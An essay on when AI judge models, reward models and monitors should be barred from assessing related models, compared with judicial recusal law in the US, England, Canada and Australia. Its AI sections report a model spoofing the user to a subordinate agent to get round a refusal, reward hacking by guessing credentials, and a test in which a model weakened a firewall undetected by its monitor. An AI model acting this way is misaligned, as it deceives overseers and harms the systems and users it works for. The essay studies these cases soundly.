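# When an AI evaluator should be disqualified from judging a related model

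## AI models that judge other models, and what shared lineage means

AI developers use AI models to grade, train and supervise other AI models, and the model doing this work often comes from the same company as the model it assesses. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, it ran what it calls an automated behavioural audit. In about 4,100 sessions, an investigator model tried to draw bad behaviour out of the new model, sometimes by playing a user with harmful aims and sometimes by giving it a sandboxed computer to work on. A separate judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving users or getting round a required human approval. The judge was Claude Mythos 5, the new model's predecessor, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Mythos 5.1.

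Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the report's alignment section, along with access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Its review was favourable, with some reservations about which incidents the draft had omitted. The review ended by describing the reviewer as "a different model from the ones this system card evaluates", which is true, but it is harder to settle whether Mythos 5 is different enough.

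The audit scored Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5. But all three are Anthropic's Claude models. If the judge were equally lenient toward all of them, their ranking would stay the same, but the whole group would look safer than it is.

### How one model comes to descend from another

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, throughout an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

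Fine-tuning continues a base model's training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. The new model starts from the base model's weights, so it keeps most of what the base model learned, including its mistakes. One base model can have many descendants, such as a chat model, a judge and a coding model.

Developers often have one model, rather than people, write the example answers used to train another. This is called distillation when the aim is to pass on the first model's abilities. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the materials for Mythos 5.1. The second model can pick up the first one's habits this way, even though no weights pass between them.

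In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains its reasoning models this way, and they learn to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, try different strategies and correct their errors. The scorer can be a simple program that checks whether code passes its tests, or another model. Either way, the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour nobody wanted. Some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, so guessing "admin123" earned a high score. Anthropic then found models guessing credentials in other computer tasks that had not shown this fault in training.

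### Judge models, reward models and monitors

An evaluator is any AI model that assesses another model's output or conduct. The most familiar kind is the judge model, a language model that takes a question, one or more answers and usually grading instructions, and produces a score or a preference, often with reasons. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". In *Poli-Bias*, a study of how language models treat countries in political conflicts, the judge receives pairs of answers that differ in the country concerned and rates each pair from 0 to 3 on five kinds of bias.

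A model's place on a leaderboard or a published claim about its safety may depend on a judge's verdict. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines one such safety claim about Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. A judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and acted on that. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or above, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. With this cut-off, a judge that habitually gave a 5 where another gave a 6 could change the published figure considerably.

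A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, which serves as the training signal for another model. Developers commonly make one by taking an existing language model, replacing the last layer (the part that predicts words) with one that outputs a score, and training it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. In the standard version, the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first answer:

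P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. These scores feed directly into the weight updates and people rarely check them individually, so a slight bias repeated across a training run can become a tendency of the finished model. Reward models and judge models differ partly in how they are used, since developers can also turn a judge's verdicts into rewards. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) lists alignment and preference learning among the areas where judge models are now standard.

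Monitors check what a model does, often while it is doing it. A monitor reads the record of an agent's work (its instructions, its commands, sometimes its chain of thought) and produces a suspicion score or an alarm. OpenAI monitors every use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and inside the company an alarm pages a human who can stop the work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from classifiers that block an action before it happens. In one case described in the Anthropic system card, a subordinate agent had refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user, so the main model tried to start a new subordinate agent with a message posing as the user. A classifier blocked the command.

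If an AI judge produces a bad ranking, the developer can redo it with another judge. A skewed training run is much harder to undo, and if a monitor lets a destructive command through, the damage may be permanent.

### Lineage and family

A model's lineage consists of the weights it started from and the models whose outputs or scores were used to train it. A model family, such as Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is a looser grouping of models from one developer that share a name, a design and much of their training data.

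Brand and lineage often coincide, but names are an unreliable guide to lineage. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested, among other evaluators, a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Its brand is Skywork and its base is Llama, which a reader knows only because the makers put both in the name. Products with different names can also share the same weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and different safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the next pair in the same way. If Fable graded Mythos, a model would be grading itself under another name. How to measure how closely models are related, and how an outsider could find out, is a separate problem.

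A system can be related to a judge model because it was built using the judge's scores, and this kind of relation is the easiest to overlook. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay on search engines and similar systems, describes how it happens. Researchers check a judge model against human graders and find that it agrees with them. System builders then find that building the judge's signal into their systems improves them, and human graders see the improvement too, so it is real. But once most of the field has done this, the leaderboard increasingly ranks systems by how closely they agree with the judge. The essay gives a joke example in which the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, so BM25 gets a perfect score.

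### Why the evaluator is so often a relative

Developers use AI evaluators because they have so many outputs to grade. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that companies turn to automated testing when the number of outputs makes manual review costly or impractical. That volume is growing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's method, reports 2,300 sessions per model for an earlier version of the audit, which now runs 4,100. Developers can also avoid paying a competitor's prices by grading with their own models on their own machines.

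Confidentiality probably matters more. To review the draft report, Mythos 5 had to read staff discussions on Slack. Some audit sessions contain copies of Anthropic's internal code, and some start from real sessions of internal work. Anthropic would have to send the same material to a rival to use the rival's model, unless the rival let its model run on Anthropic's computers. Even METR (2026), a trusted outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, got less access than Mythos 5 did. It had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

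The developer's own model may also be the most capable evaluator available. Anthropic says that faulty training tasks like the login screens got past its checks partly because it had tested them with older, less capable models, which failed to find the tricks that the newer model found. Replacing a strong related model with a weak unrelated one could therefore make an assessment worse. This argument has limits, since several companies now have very capable models. Often an unrelated model with the necessary skill exists but hasn't been given access to the evidence.

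Researchers outside the companies can leave the judge's own model family out of the test, but a developer assessing its own unreleased model cannot. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge and tested no other Anthropic model, so the judge never scored its own family. GLM-4.7, a second judge from another family, then rescored everything and produced consistent rankings.

### Bias, incompetence and shared error

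A related evaluator can make mistakes without favouring any model. Judge models may give the same text different scores on repeated runs, or reward an answer for its length. As Lagonsin notes, a lenient judge can look accurate if most of the answers it grades are good, even though it fails to catch the bad ones. Such incompetence may be serious, but it affects related and unrelated models alike, and the remedy is a better evaluator from any family.

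A judge is biased towards a related model when its score depends on whose work it is. Anthropic tests for one form of this bias by showing a model transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and saying in some runs that Claude produced them and in others that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told that the author was Claude, by about 0.1 points out of 10. The transcripts are the same in both conditions, so their quality cannot explain the gap. The test would not detect bias caused by a relative's familiar style, because the style is the same under either label. Bias can also count against similar models. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), two of six judges marked down answers from models that generate text by the same method as they do.

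Shared error is the hardest of these faults to detect. Suppose a judge and a related model have the same false belief about 5 questions in a test of 100. The related model answers 90 correctly, and its 10 mistakes include those 5. An unrelated model also answers 90 correctly, but gets those 5 right. If the judge is accurate on everything else, it will give the related model 95 and the unrelated model 85. Hiding the models' names would not remove this ten-point gap. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) concludes that agreement between a judge and a related model does not automatically count as independent verification, and looks for dependence in the pattern of the models' mistakes. An outside judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ, and *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that models from different families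 still share pretraining text.

One result can fit all these explanations. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task on a real Linux machine, such as weakening a firewall, while Claude Opus 4.8 acted as monitor. With the prompts that worked best for the attacker, Mythos 5.1 finished the side task undetected in about 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13% with it. Opus 4.8 may be too weak for the job, it may be lenient towards Claude models, or it may overlook the same things that Mythos 5.1 overlooks. Running a monitor of similar ability from another family over the same transcripts would help separate these possibilities, but could not fully distinguish favouritism from shared error.

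A disqualification rule has to settle when an evaluator's relation to the judged model is enough to remove it, and when somebody must show that it is biased. Requiring proof puts the burden on outsiders, who would need transcripts and model access that the developer controls. If the proof had to be of favouritism, the rule would also miss errors that the two models share. Removing every related evaluator would exclude some of the most capable ones, including any that show no favouritism, and might leave nobody able to do the work. Courts have faced the same choice about human judges, and they treat some ties differently from others.

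## The grounds on which the law removes a judge

Section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code sets two rules for when a federal judge must withdraw from a case. Subsection (a) is a general test that covers any proceeding "in which his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". Subsection (b) lists specific ties to a case that disqualify a judge. For most of these, a challenger has to prove only that the tie exists, and the judge must withdraw even if he or she is in fact impartial.

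### What the list contains

The first ground is personal bias for or against a party, and it is the only one that requires proof of bias itself. The same paragraph of the law also disqualifies a judge who has personal knowledge of disputed facts, such as one who saw the car crash that the parties are suing over. What a judge learns or concludes from the evidence in court does not ordinarily count as personal knowledge or bias.

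The law also removes judges who have already worked on the dispute. A judge who used to be in private practice must withdraw if he acted as a lawyer in the matter, or if a colleague did so while they practised together, even if the judge never saw the colleague's file. The rule for former government lawyers is narrower and applies only if the judge personally took part as counsel, adviser or material witness, or gave an opinion on the merits of that particular case. Congress probably made this distinction because a prosecutor's office handles so many cases. If each case disqualified everyone who had worked there, a former prosecutor could hear few criminal cases for years.

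The financial ground is the strictest. A judge must withdraw if he knows that he, his spouse or a minor child living at home has a financial interest in a party or in the subject of the case, and the statute counts ownership of any interest, "however small". One $50 share in a large bank therefore removes a judge from a $1,000 dispute with that bank, although the result could not move the share price. But shares held through a mutual fund don't count unless the judge helps to manage the fund, so a judge with $500,000 in such a fund can hear a case against any company in it. The rule is thus too strict in some cases and too lenient in others, but anyone with a list of the judge's investments can apply it in a minute. A judge can't avoid it by staying ignorant of his investments, because subsection (c) requires him to keep himself informed about his own finances and make a reasonable effort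 to know his household's.

Other kinds of interest disqualify a judge only if the outcome could substantially affect them. This less strict standard also applies to the interests of most of the judge's relatives. If his adult daughter owns a single share in the bank, he can normally stay on the case.

A judge must withdraw if a close relative is a party, an officer, director or trustee of a party, a lawyer in the proceeding or a likely material witness. Close relatives are those within the third degree of relationship to the judge or the judge's spouse, and the rule also covers those relatives' spouses.

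### Counting degrees of relationship

The statute calculates degrees "according to the civil law system", a method that comes from Roman law. To find the degree between two people, start with one of them, climb one generation at a time to their nearest common ancestor, and then come down to the other. Each generation is one step, and the degree is the total:

degree = steps up + steps down

Here is part of a judge's family, with the degree of each relative in brackets:

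```
                 Grandmother (2)
                 /             \
          Mother (1)          Aunt (3)
          /        \               \
      JUDGE     Brother (2)    First cousin (4)
        |            |               |
  Daughter (1)   Niece (3)    Cousin's son (5)
```

The judge's mother is one step away. The brother is two steps away, one up to the mother and one down to him. The aunt is three steps away, two up to the grandmother and one down, and the aunt's child, the judge's first cousin, is four. The judge must withdraw if the aunt appears as a lawyer in the case. Nothing on the list requires withdrawal for a first cousin, so a challenger has to rely on the general test.

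For direct ancestors and descendants, degrees are counted in only one direction, so a great-grandmother is in the third degree and falls within the rule. Including relatives by marriage produces odder results. The rule covers the husband of the judge's husband's aunt, though the judge may barely know him, but not a first cousin who grew up in the same house as the judge.

Which relatives a "third degree" limit covers depends on how the degrees are counted. An older method in church law counted only the longer of the two lines of descent from the common ancestor, which put first cousins in the second degree and second cousins in the third. Under that method, the limit would include second cousins, who are six steps apart in the civil count.

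Any such rule needs a cut-off, because everyone is related if you trace their ancestry back far enough. In his London Review of Books essay *When should a judge not be a judge*, the English appeal judge Stephen Sedley describes how a party in 1572 challenged a juror for being related to the other side in the ninth degree. The court answered that all people are cousins through Adam and Eve, but "the further removed blood is, the more cool it is".

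### Why a relative's role might sway a judge

A judge in West Virginia had to work out the purpose of the family rule when a defendant, Miguel Quinones, challenged him over the judge's son. The son had been the US Attorney, the district's chief federal prosecutor, until December 31, 2015. His office had referred Quinones to federal investigators in late 2013, but nobody filed a criminal complaint until June 14, 2016, five and a half months after the son left. Quinones asked the judge to withdraw under both the list and the general test.

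Judge Goodwin's opinion for the US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia in *United States of America v. Miguel Quinones* (2016) identifies three ways a lawyer's kinship with the judge could matter. The relative may gain or lose money or reputation by the result, and the judge may care about that or share in the benefit. The relative may tell the judge facts that the other side never gets to contest. The judge may also favour the relative, perhaps without noticing, and find the relative's arguments more persuasive than a stranger's. Other paragraphs of section 455 already deal with interests and private knowledge, so Judge Goodwin concluded that the ban on lawyer-relatives must be aimed at something less tangible that comes from the relative's presence in the case.

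Judge Goodwin then refused to withdraw. The list covers a relative who "is acting as a lawyer in the proceeding", and his son no longer was. He was comfortable reading it so literally partly because the general test would catch dangerous cases that the list missed. Under that test, he considered how things would look to a reasonable, well-informed observer who is not unduly suspicious. He would have withdrawn if the prosecution had begun while his son was in office. If there had only been an investigation during that time, he thought the answer should depend on how much his son had personally done and known, and how publicly people connected his son with the investigation. Neither side alleged that his son had been involved at all.

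The statute's list can be short and mechanical because the general test can reach situations the list leaves out. Without that test, courts would be under pressure to stretch "is acting" to cover fathers, sons and old cases that Congress never mentioned.

### How the list grew

Under English common law, the rules that judges built up case by case, only a direct financial interest disqualified a judge, so a judge could hear a relative's case. Church law disqualified judges on much broader grounds. Sedley's London Review of Books essay describes its rule, which early Scottish courts adopted, against judges connected to a party by blood, marriage, friendship, enmity or earlier work as the party's advocate.

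Congress started from the narrow English rule and widened it over nearly two centuries. A 1792 law covered judges who were "concerned in interest" and added those who had acted as a lawyer for either party. In 1821 Congress added judges related to a party. The Judicial Code of 1911 kept these grounds for district judges, and a separate section let a party file a sworn statement that the judge was personally biased.

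The law took longer to address judges whose relatives appeared as lawyers. The American Bar Association considered a strict ban in 1924 and rejected it. In 1942 the federal judges' governing body advised judges to avoid such cases, and in 1948 Congress added a judge's connection to a party's attorney to the disqualification statute. Congress also extended the statute to every federal judge and justice. But a judge had to withdraw over such a connection only if it made it improper "in his opinion" for him to sit, and an interest in the case disqualified him only if it was "substantial."

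Both qualifications disappeared in 1974, when Congress rewrote section 455 to match the bar association's new code of conduct. The test became whether the judge's impartiality could reasonably be doubted, rather than whether the judge thought it proper to sit. A financial interest also no longer had to be "substantial" to disqualify a judge, and any interest counted, "however small". Each change removed a question that the judge had the strongest reason to answer in his own favor. I think these changes were the most important development in the statute's history, more important than the growing number of grounds.

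The reasons for disqualification had widened too. Judge Goodwin's opinion describes two aims, a fair trial for the parties and public confidence in the courts. An impartial judge gives the parties a fair hearing, but the public may still distrust the result if that judge owns part of the winning company. According to the opinion, earlier law had concentrated on the litigant's right to a fair judge, but the bar association's 1972 code made public confidence the main justification.

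### Automatic disqualification in England

English courts had removed a judge for the sake of appearances long before that. In 1852 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, heard an appeal by a solicitor named Dimes, who had fought a canal company for years over a piece of land. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor and head of the judiciary, had affirmed an order in the company's favour while owning shares in it. The shares were worth several thousand pounds, according to the headnote in vLex's *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal (Proprietors of)*. Dimes hadn't known about them, and Lord Cottenham had apparently forgotten them.

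The House of Lords set aside Lord Cottenham's decision without considering whether a reasonable person would have suspected him of bias. According to the summary of *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others*, Lord Campbell thought no one could suppose that the shares had influenced Lord Cottenham "in the remotest degree". He nevertheless wanted lower tribunals to learn from the case to "avoid the appearance of labouring under such an influence". Dimes gained little from the ruling, because Lord Cottenham had only affirmed another judge's order, which still stood.

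For almost 150 years, the law automatically disqualified judges only if they were a party to the case or had money or property at stake in it. Then in October 1998, London police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former military ruler, whom Spain wanted to try for torture and other crimes. On November 25 the House of Lords decided by three votes to two that he had no immunity as a former head of state. Amnesty International had joined the appeal, and its barristers had argued against immunity. Lord Hoffmann, who voted with the majority, was an unpaid director and the chair of Amnesty International Charity Limited, which Amnesty controlled and used for its charitable work. Pinochet's lawyers learned of this only after they had lost.

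A new panel cancelled the decision in December, in the ruling known as *Pinochet (No 2)*. Lord Browne-Wilkinson (1999), who gave the leading reasons, did not accept that Lord Hoffmann was a party, because the judge, the charity and Amnesty were legally separate. He agreed that nobody stood to gain money. But he reasoned that a financial interest disqualifies a judge because people should not judge their own cause, and here the cause was a particular legal result, which Amnesty had joined the case to obtain and which the charity also wanted. A judge who helped to run the charity therefore had an interest in the outcome, even though the charity was a separate company, because it and Amnesty were in substance parts of one movement.

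Because the disqualification was automatic, the panel did not need to consider that Lord Hoffmann's wife worked for Amnesty or that he had helped with a fundraising appeal. It did not find that he was biased. Lord Browne-Wilkinson tried to keep the new rule narrow, so that ordinary charity work would not normally disqualify a judge. He listed the critical facts: Amnesty was a party, it had joined to argue for a particular result, and the judge was a director of a closely allied charity with the same aim.

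The reasoning is persuasive on those facts, but it is harder to limit than a rule about shares, because lawyers can check share ownership in a register but can argue at length about whether someone is promoting a cause. One of the other judges suggested that a strong commitment to a cause might sometimes be enough to shake public confidence. Sedley's essay reports criticism that this goes too far, because it would be hard to find a competent court for a controversial case if every judge with sympathies had to withdraw.

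Later in 1999 the Court of Appeal narrowed the automatic rule in *Locabail*, a group of five challenges to judges. Maitland Chambers' *Locabail (UK) Ltd v (1) Bayfield Properties Ltd* (1999) summarises the test as whether the outcome could "realistically and directly affect the judge's interest". Under that test, an English judge with one $50 share in a bank could probably hear the $1,000 dispute that an American federal judge would have to give up.

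### The fair-minded observer

Every system also needs a way to deal with unlisted ties, such as friendships, old quarrels and careless remarks. English courts used to decide for themselves whether there was a "real danger" of bias. Australian and other courts objected that this neglected appearances, because judges may trust a colleague more readily than the public does.

The House of Lords changed the test for possible bias in *Porter v Magill* in 2001. Westminster City Council had sold homes at a discount, which cost the city £31 million according to Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence*. An auditor found wilful misconduct and held the council's leader, Shirley Porter, liable for the loss. She argued that he had shown bias by giving a press conference during his investigation. Lord Hope asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer, after considering the facts, would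 see "a real possibility that the tribunal was biased". The Lords found no such possibility and rejected Porter's argument. *When not to sit* (Cooper, 2007), which advises members of British tribunals, treats Lord Hope's test as the key one for any challenge based on possible bias.

The observer is imaginary, so courts have had to describe this person's temperament. New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008) reports a House of Lords ruling that the observer is "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious". Judges can state what they knew at the time, and the court may consider the statement but need not accept it at face value.

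The test can apply to ties that no list of forbidden ties covers, as a 2003 case shows. An employment appeal tribunal included lay (non-lawyer) members, and one side's barrister had previously sat as a judge alongside lay members of the same tribunal. The Law Gazette reports that the House of Lords saw a real possibility that a lay member might be subconsciously biased towards the arguments of a former colleague on the bench. The tribunal itself and a majority of the Court of Appeal had found no such problem on the same facts.

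That disagreement supports a complaint about the whole approach. Groves (2009) argues in *The Rule Against Bias* that the observer's objectivity is often "a mirage", and that judges attribute their own opinions to the observer. I think the complaint is largely right, but that doesn't mean courts should abandon the test. Judges who have to explain what an outsider would make of the facts must at least set those facts out, and a higher court can then disagree with their assessment.

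### Canada and Australia

Canadian courts decide whether to disqualify a judge by asking how the matter would look to an informed person who viewed it "realistically and practically" and had thought it through. That wording comes from the dissent in a 1976 case, and later courts adopted it. The case concerned the chair of the national energy regulator, who had helped to plan a pipeline project that later came before him for approval. The Supreme Court disqualified him.

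Under the full Canadian test, a decision-maker is disqualified if an informed person would think it more likely than not that the decision-maker would fail to decide fairly, consciously or unconsciously. Read literally, this sets a high bar. If an informed person put the chance of bias at 30%, that would surely be a real possibility under the English test, but it would fall well short of the Canadian one. One Canadian judge objected that a decision-maker with an even chance of being biased could stay under this wording, and proposed asking whether a reasonable person could conclude that the decision-maker "might well be prone to bias". Canadian courts also disregard evidence that the decision-maker was in fact fair, because actual bias is a separate question.

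Australia's High Court put more weight on the reasoning behind a challenge. In *Ebner v Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000), two judges had heard cases that could affect a bank in which they owned shares, but neither case could noticeably change the shares' value. The challengers relied on the old rule that any direct financial interest, however small, disqualifies a judge. The High Court dismissed both appeals and held that shareholdings, too, fall under the general test of whether a fair-minded member of the public could reasonably fear that the judge might not decide the question impartially.

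The majority required two steps from anyone who makes such a challenge. The challenger must identify what might lead the judge to decide the case other than on its merits, and then explain the logical connection between the two. A court can assess whether the fear is reasonable only after both steps are complete. Merely asserting that the judge has an "interest" is not enough. In *Ebner* the second step failed because the result could not change the value of the judge's shares, so he had nothing to gain by favouring the bank.

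This way of arguing is demanding and useful because it forces people to say what they fear. Its weakness is that it requires someone who understands the mechanism. The arithmetic is easy for a small shareholding, but a challenger may have good reason to worry about a connection long before anyone can trace how it works.

### A short list and a general test

American and English law both have a short list of ties that disqualify a judge once proved, and a broader test for everything else. Australia goes furthest in merging the list into the broader test, but even there a substantial and direct financial interest in the outcome will ordinarily disqualify a judge. The Canadian test serves the same purpose as the English fair-minded observer test but is worded differently.

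The ties that automatically disqualify a judge are mostly ones a clerk could check from records, such as a register of shares, a family tree or a list of former clients. Lord Browne-Wilkinson left friendship to the test of apparent bias, although a close friend could easily sway a judge more than a forgotten shareholding or an aunt by marriage could. No record shows how close two friends are, so a court has to look at the circumstances.

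A rule for AI evaluators could use the same arrangement, with different ties on its list. But the courts in these cases did not measure how often judges with such ties favour the party they are tied to. In *Dimes*, the court disqualified a judge even though Lord Campbell believed the tie had not influenced him at all.

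## When the law presumes bias, and whether human judges bear it out

Even without section 455, the US Constitution would require some judges to withdraw. It bars government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and since 1927 the Supreme Court has held that certain ties between a judge and a case violate this guarantee. The Court had no statutory list to apply in these cases, so it had to explain why a tie justified presuming bias that nobody had proved.

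### Judges with something to gain

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try people for possessing alcohol anywhere in the county, without a jury. The mayor of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people in the same county as Cincinnati, fined Tumey $100 and charged him $12 in costs. The mayor kept the $12 and would have earned nothing from the trial if he had acquitted Tumey. Costs like these brought him $696.35 in less than eight months, on top of his salary. The village also kept half of each fine, and the mayor looked after its finances. When most of the village's voters signed a petition against the arrangement, he answered that he would keep the "Liquor Court" going if the village needed the money.

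Chief Justice Taft wrote that a procedure is unconstitutional if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to forget the prosecution's burden of proof. He conceded that some mayors would not let $12 influence them, but his test concerned the average person rather than this particular mayor.

A year later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction in *Dugan v. Ohio*, where the mayor did only judicial work and drew the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted. Fines went into the fund that paid him, but the Court thought this too remote "to warrant a presumption of bias". In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) the mayor kept none of the fines either, but he was responsible for the village's finances, and his court supplied a substantial part of its income. The Court threw out the conviction because a mayor with a budget to balance may be tempted to convict even if he doesn't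 profit personally.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) describes an earlier case, *Aetna v. Lavoie* (1986), in which an Alabama judge had a more personal stake. He cast the deciding vote on the state's highest court to uphold punitive damages against an insurance company that had refused in bad faith to pay a claim. At the time, he was the lead plaintiff in a nearly identical lawsuit in Alabama's lower courts, so his ruling increased what the insurer he was suing stood to lose. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should not have sat, without asking whether the lawsuit had influenced him. The other Alabama judges might have belonged to a class action against their own insurers, but the Court considered that interest too slight to disqualify them.

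### Judges who were also accusers

A judge can have a stake in a conviction without earning anything from it. In *In re Murchison* (1955), state law let a judge act as a "one-man grand jury", questioning witnesses in secret to decide whether to bring charges. The judge charged one witness he thought was lying and another who refused to answer without a lawyer. He then tried and convicted both men himself.

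The Supreme Court set the convictions aside for two reasons. The judge had helped to accuse the men, so he could not be wholly disinterested in whether they were convicted. He would also find it very hard to forget what he had seen and heard in the secret session, and the defence had little chance to contest it at the trial.

A broad reading of *Murchison* would stop many government agencies from working, since they often investigate a complaint and then rule on it. The Court limited *Murchison* in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical licensing board had investigated a doctor who performed abortions, and it planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. He argued that the board could not fairly judge charges from its own investigation. The Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that judges regularly decide there is enough evidence to arrest someone and later preside at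 the trial, and that finding enough evidence for a charge doesn't commit anyone to finding the charge proved.

*Withrow* therefore starts from a presumption that people who decide cases are honest. A challenger can overcome it by showing that, given how people's minds work, a particular arrangement creates too great a risk of bias or prejudgment. Combining the roles of investigator and judge is not enough by itself to overcome the presumption.

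In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Court applied *Murchison* to a former prosecutor. Ronald Castille was Philadelphia's district attorney in the 1980s and personally approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams, whom a jury then convicted of murder and sentenced to death. Almost thirty years later, a state judge found that prosecutors had withheld evidence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. Castille, by then chief justice of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, refused to withdraw from the case, and his court overturned the order.

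The US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that Castille should have recused himself, because as a prosecutor he had taken a significant personal part in a critical decision about prosecuting the same man in the same case. The Court said it made no difference that Castille's colleagues had all voted the same way he did, since judges discuss cases in private and outsiders can't tell how far one judge has swayed the rest. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, partly because the question before Castille as a judge differed from the one he had decided as a prosecutor.

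### A company chairman helps to elect a judge

*Caperton* extended the presumption of bias to judges who may feel grateful to a litigant. In August 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered the A. T. Massey Coal Company to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his mining companies for fraud and for interfering with their contracts. Before the appeal, voters were due to fill a seat on the five-member court that would hear it. Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer, Brent Benjamin, defeat the sitting judge. Only $1,000 went to Benjamin's campaign, while almost $2.5 million went to an outside group that opposed his rival and the rest paid for letters and advertisements. Blankenship spent more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined, and Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote.

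Benjamin refused three times to withdraw from the appeal. The court twice overturned the verdict by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority each time. Between those rulings, two of his colleagues withdrew. One had been photographed on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera, and the other had publicly criticised Blankenship's election spending. Benjamin, as acting chief justice, chose their replacements.

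The US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Benjamin should not have sat. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion took its test from *Withrow*, which requires a judge to withdraw when the probability of actual bias is "too high to be constitutionally tolerable". To apply this test, Kennedy compared Blankenship's spending with the total raised and spent in the election and considered its apparent effect on the result. He also gave weight to the timing, because it was foreseeable in 2004 that the winner would hear Massey's appeal. No one may judge his own case, and Kennedy thought a similar danger can arise when a litigant chooses the judge in his own case without the other side's consent.

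Nobody alleged that Benjamin and Blankenship had made a deal, and the Court did not find that Benjamin was biased. Kennedy accepted that Benjamin had searched his motives and found nothing improper. But a judge may misread his own motives, he examines them in private, and a higher court can't easily check the result. The legal test is therefore whether the average judge in that position would be likely to stay neutral. This reasoning is strongest when nobody can rerun the decision with the tie removed. Researchers can sometimes do this with an AI model.

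### Chief Justice Roberts's forty questions

Roberts argued in dissent that the Court had replaced a clear rule with one that had no limits. Until then, he wrote, the Constitution had disqualified judges only when they had a financial interest in the result or were trying certain kinds of criminal contempt. In other cases, courts presumed that judges would keep their oaths, unless a statute or court rule disqualified them. He added that a "probability of bias" could arise from friendship, an old job, a club membership, a past speech or a religion, and that none of these had ever been enough to disqualify a judge under the Constitution.

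He then listed 40 questions that lower courts would have to answer, including how much money is too much and whether the probability of bias fades as the election recedes. Others were whether it matters that the judge has often ruled against the supporter, and whether a judge owes a "debt of hostility" to someone who spent heavily to defeat him. Judges would have to work out why a candidate had won and whether he felt grateful, which they have no special ability to do.

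The majority said the facts were extreme, but Roberts objected that every later litigant would call his own case the most extreme yet. He pointed out that the Court had created a similar exception in 1989, for the "rare case" in which a civil penalty was so large that it amounted to a second criminal punishment, and had abandoned it as unworkable eight years later. He also doubted that Blankenship had chosen his judge, because a group on the other side had spent about $2 million, Benjamin's opponent had damaged himself with a strange speech, and all but one of the state's major newspapers had endorsed Benjamin.

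Roberts's most important argument was that motions accusing judges of probable bias would damage public trust in the courts more than an occasional wrong refusal to withdraw, because people would hear the accusations even when they were groundless. Justice Scalia added that lawyers in the 39 states that elect judges would gain another tactic and many billable hours.

Kennedy replied that Massey's side had found no other comparable case of campaign spending. The standards in *Monroeville* and *Murchison* had been just as imprecise, and neither had led to a flood of motions. Almost every state also had a code of conduct stricter than the Constitution, so courts would settle most disputes without reaching the constitutional question.

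This answers the worry about a flood of recusal motions better than the worry about vagueness. Kennedy never said how probable bias has to be, or how he had estimated it for Benjamin. *Williams* later answered one of the 40 questions by holding that the challenged judge's vote need not have decided the case, but most of the others concern campaign money, which was not at issue in *Williams*. The test is tolerable as a last resort because more detailed codes handle most cases first. If it were the only rule, judges and litigants would have to guess when recusal was required, much as Roberts feared.

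Kennedy appealed to what "experience teaches" about bias but, like the courts in *Dimes* and *Pinochet*, offered no measurements. None of the constitutional cases presumes bias just because a judge and a party belong to the same group, and the Court in *Tumey* said that kinship and personal bias were generally matters for legislatures. Economists, however, have measured how shared ethnicity and nationality affect judges' decisions.

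### Judges and litigants of the same ethnicity

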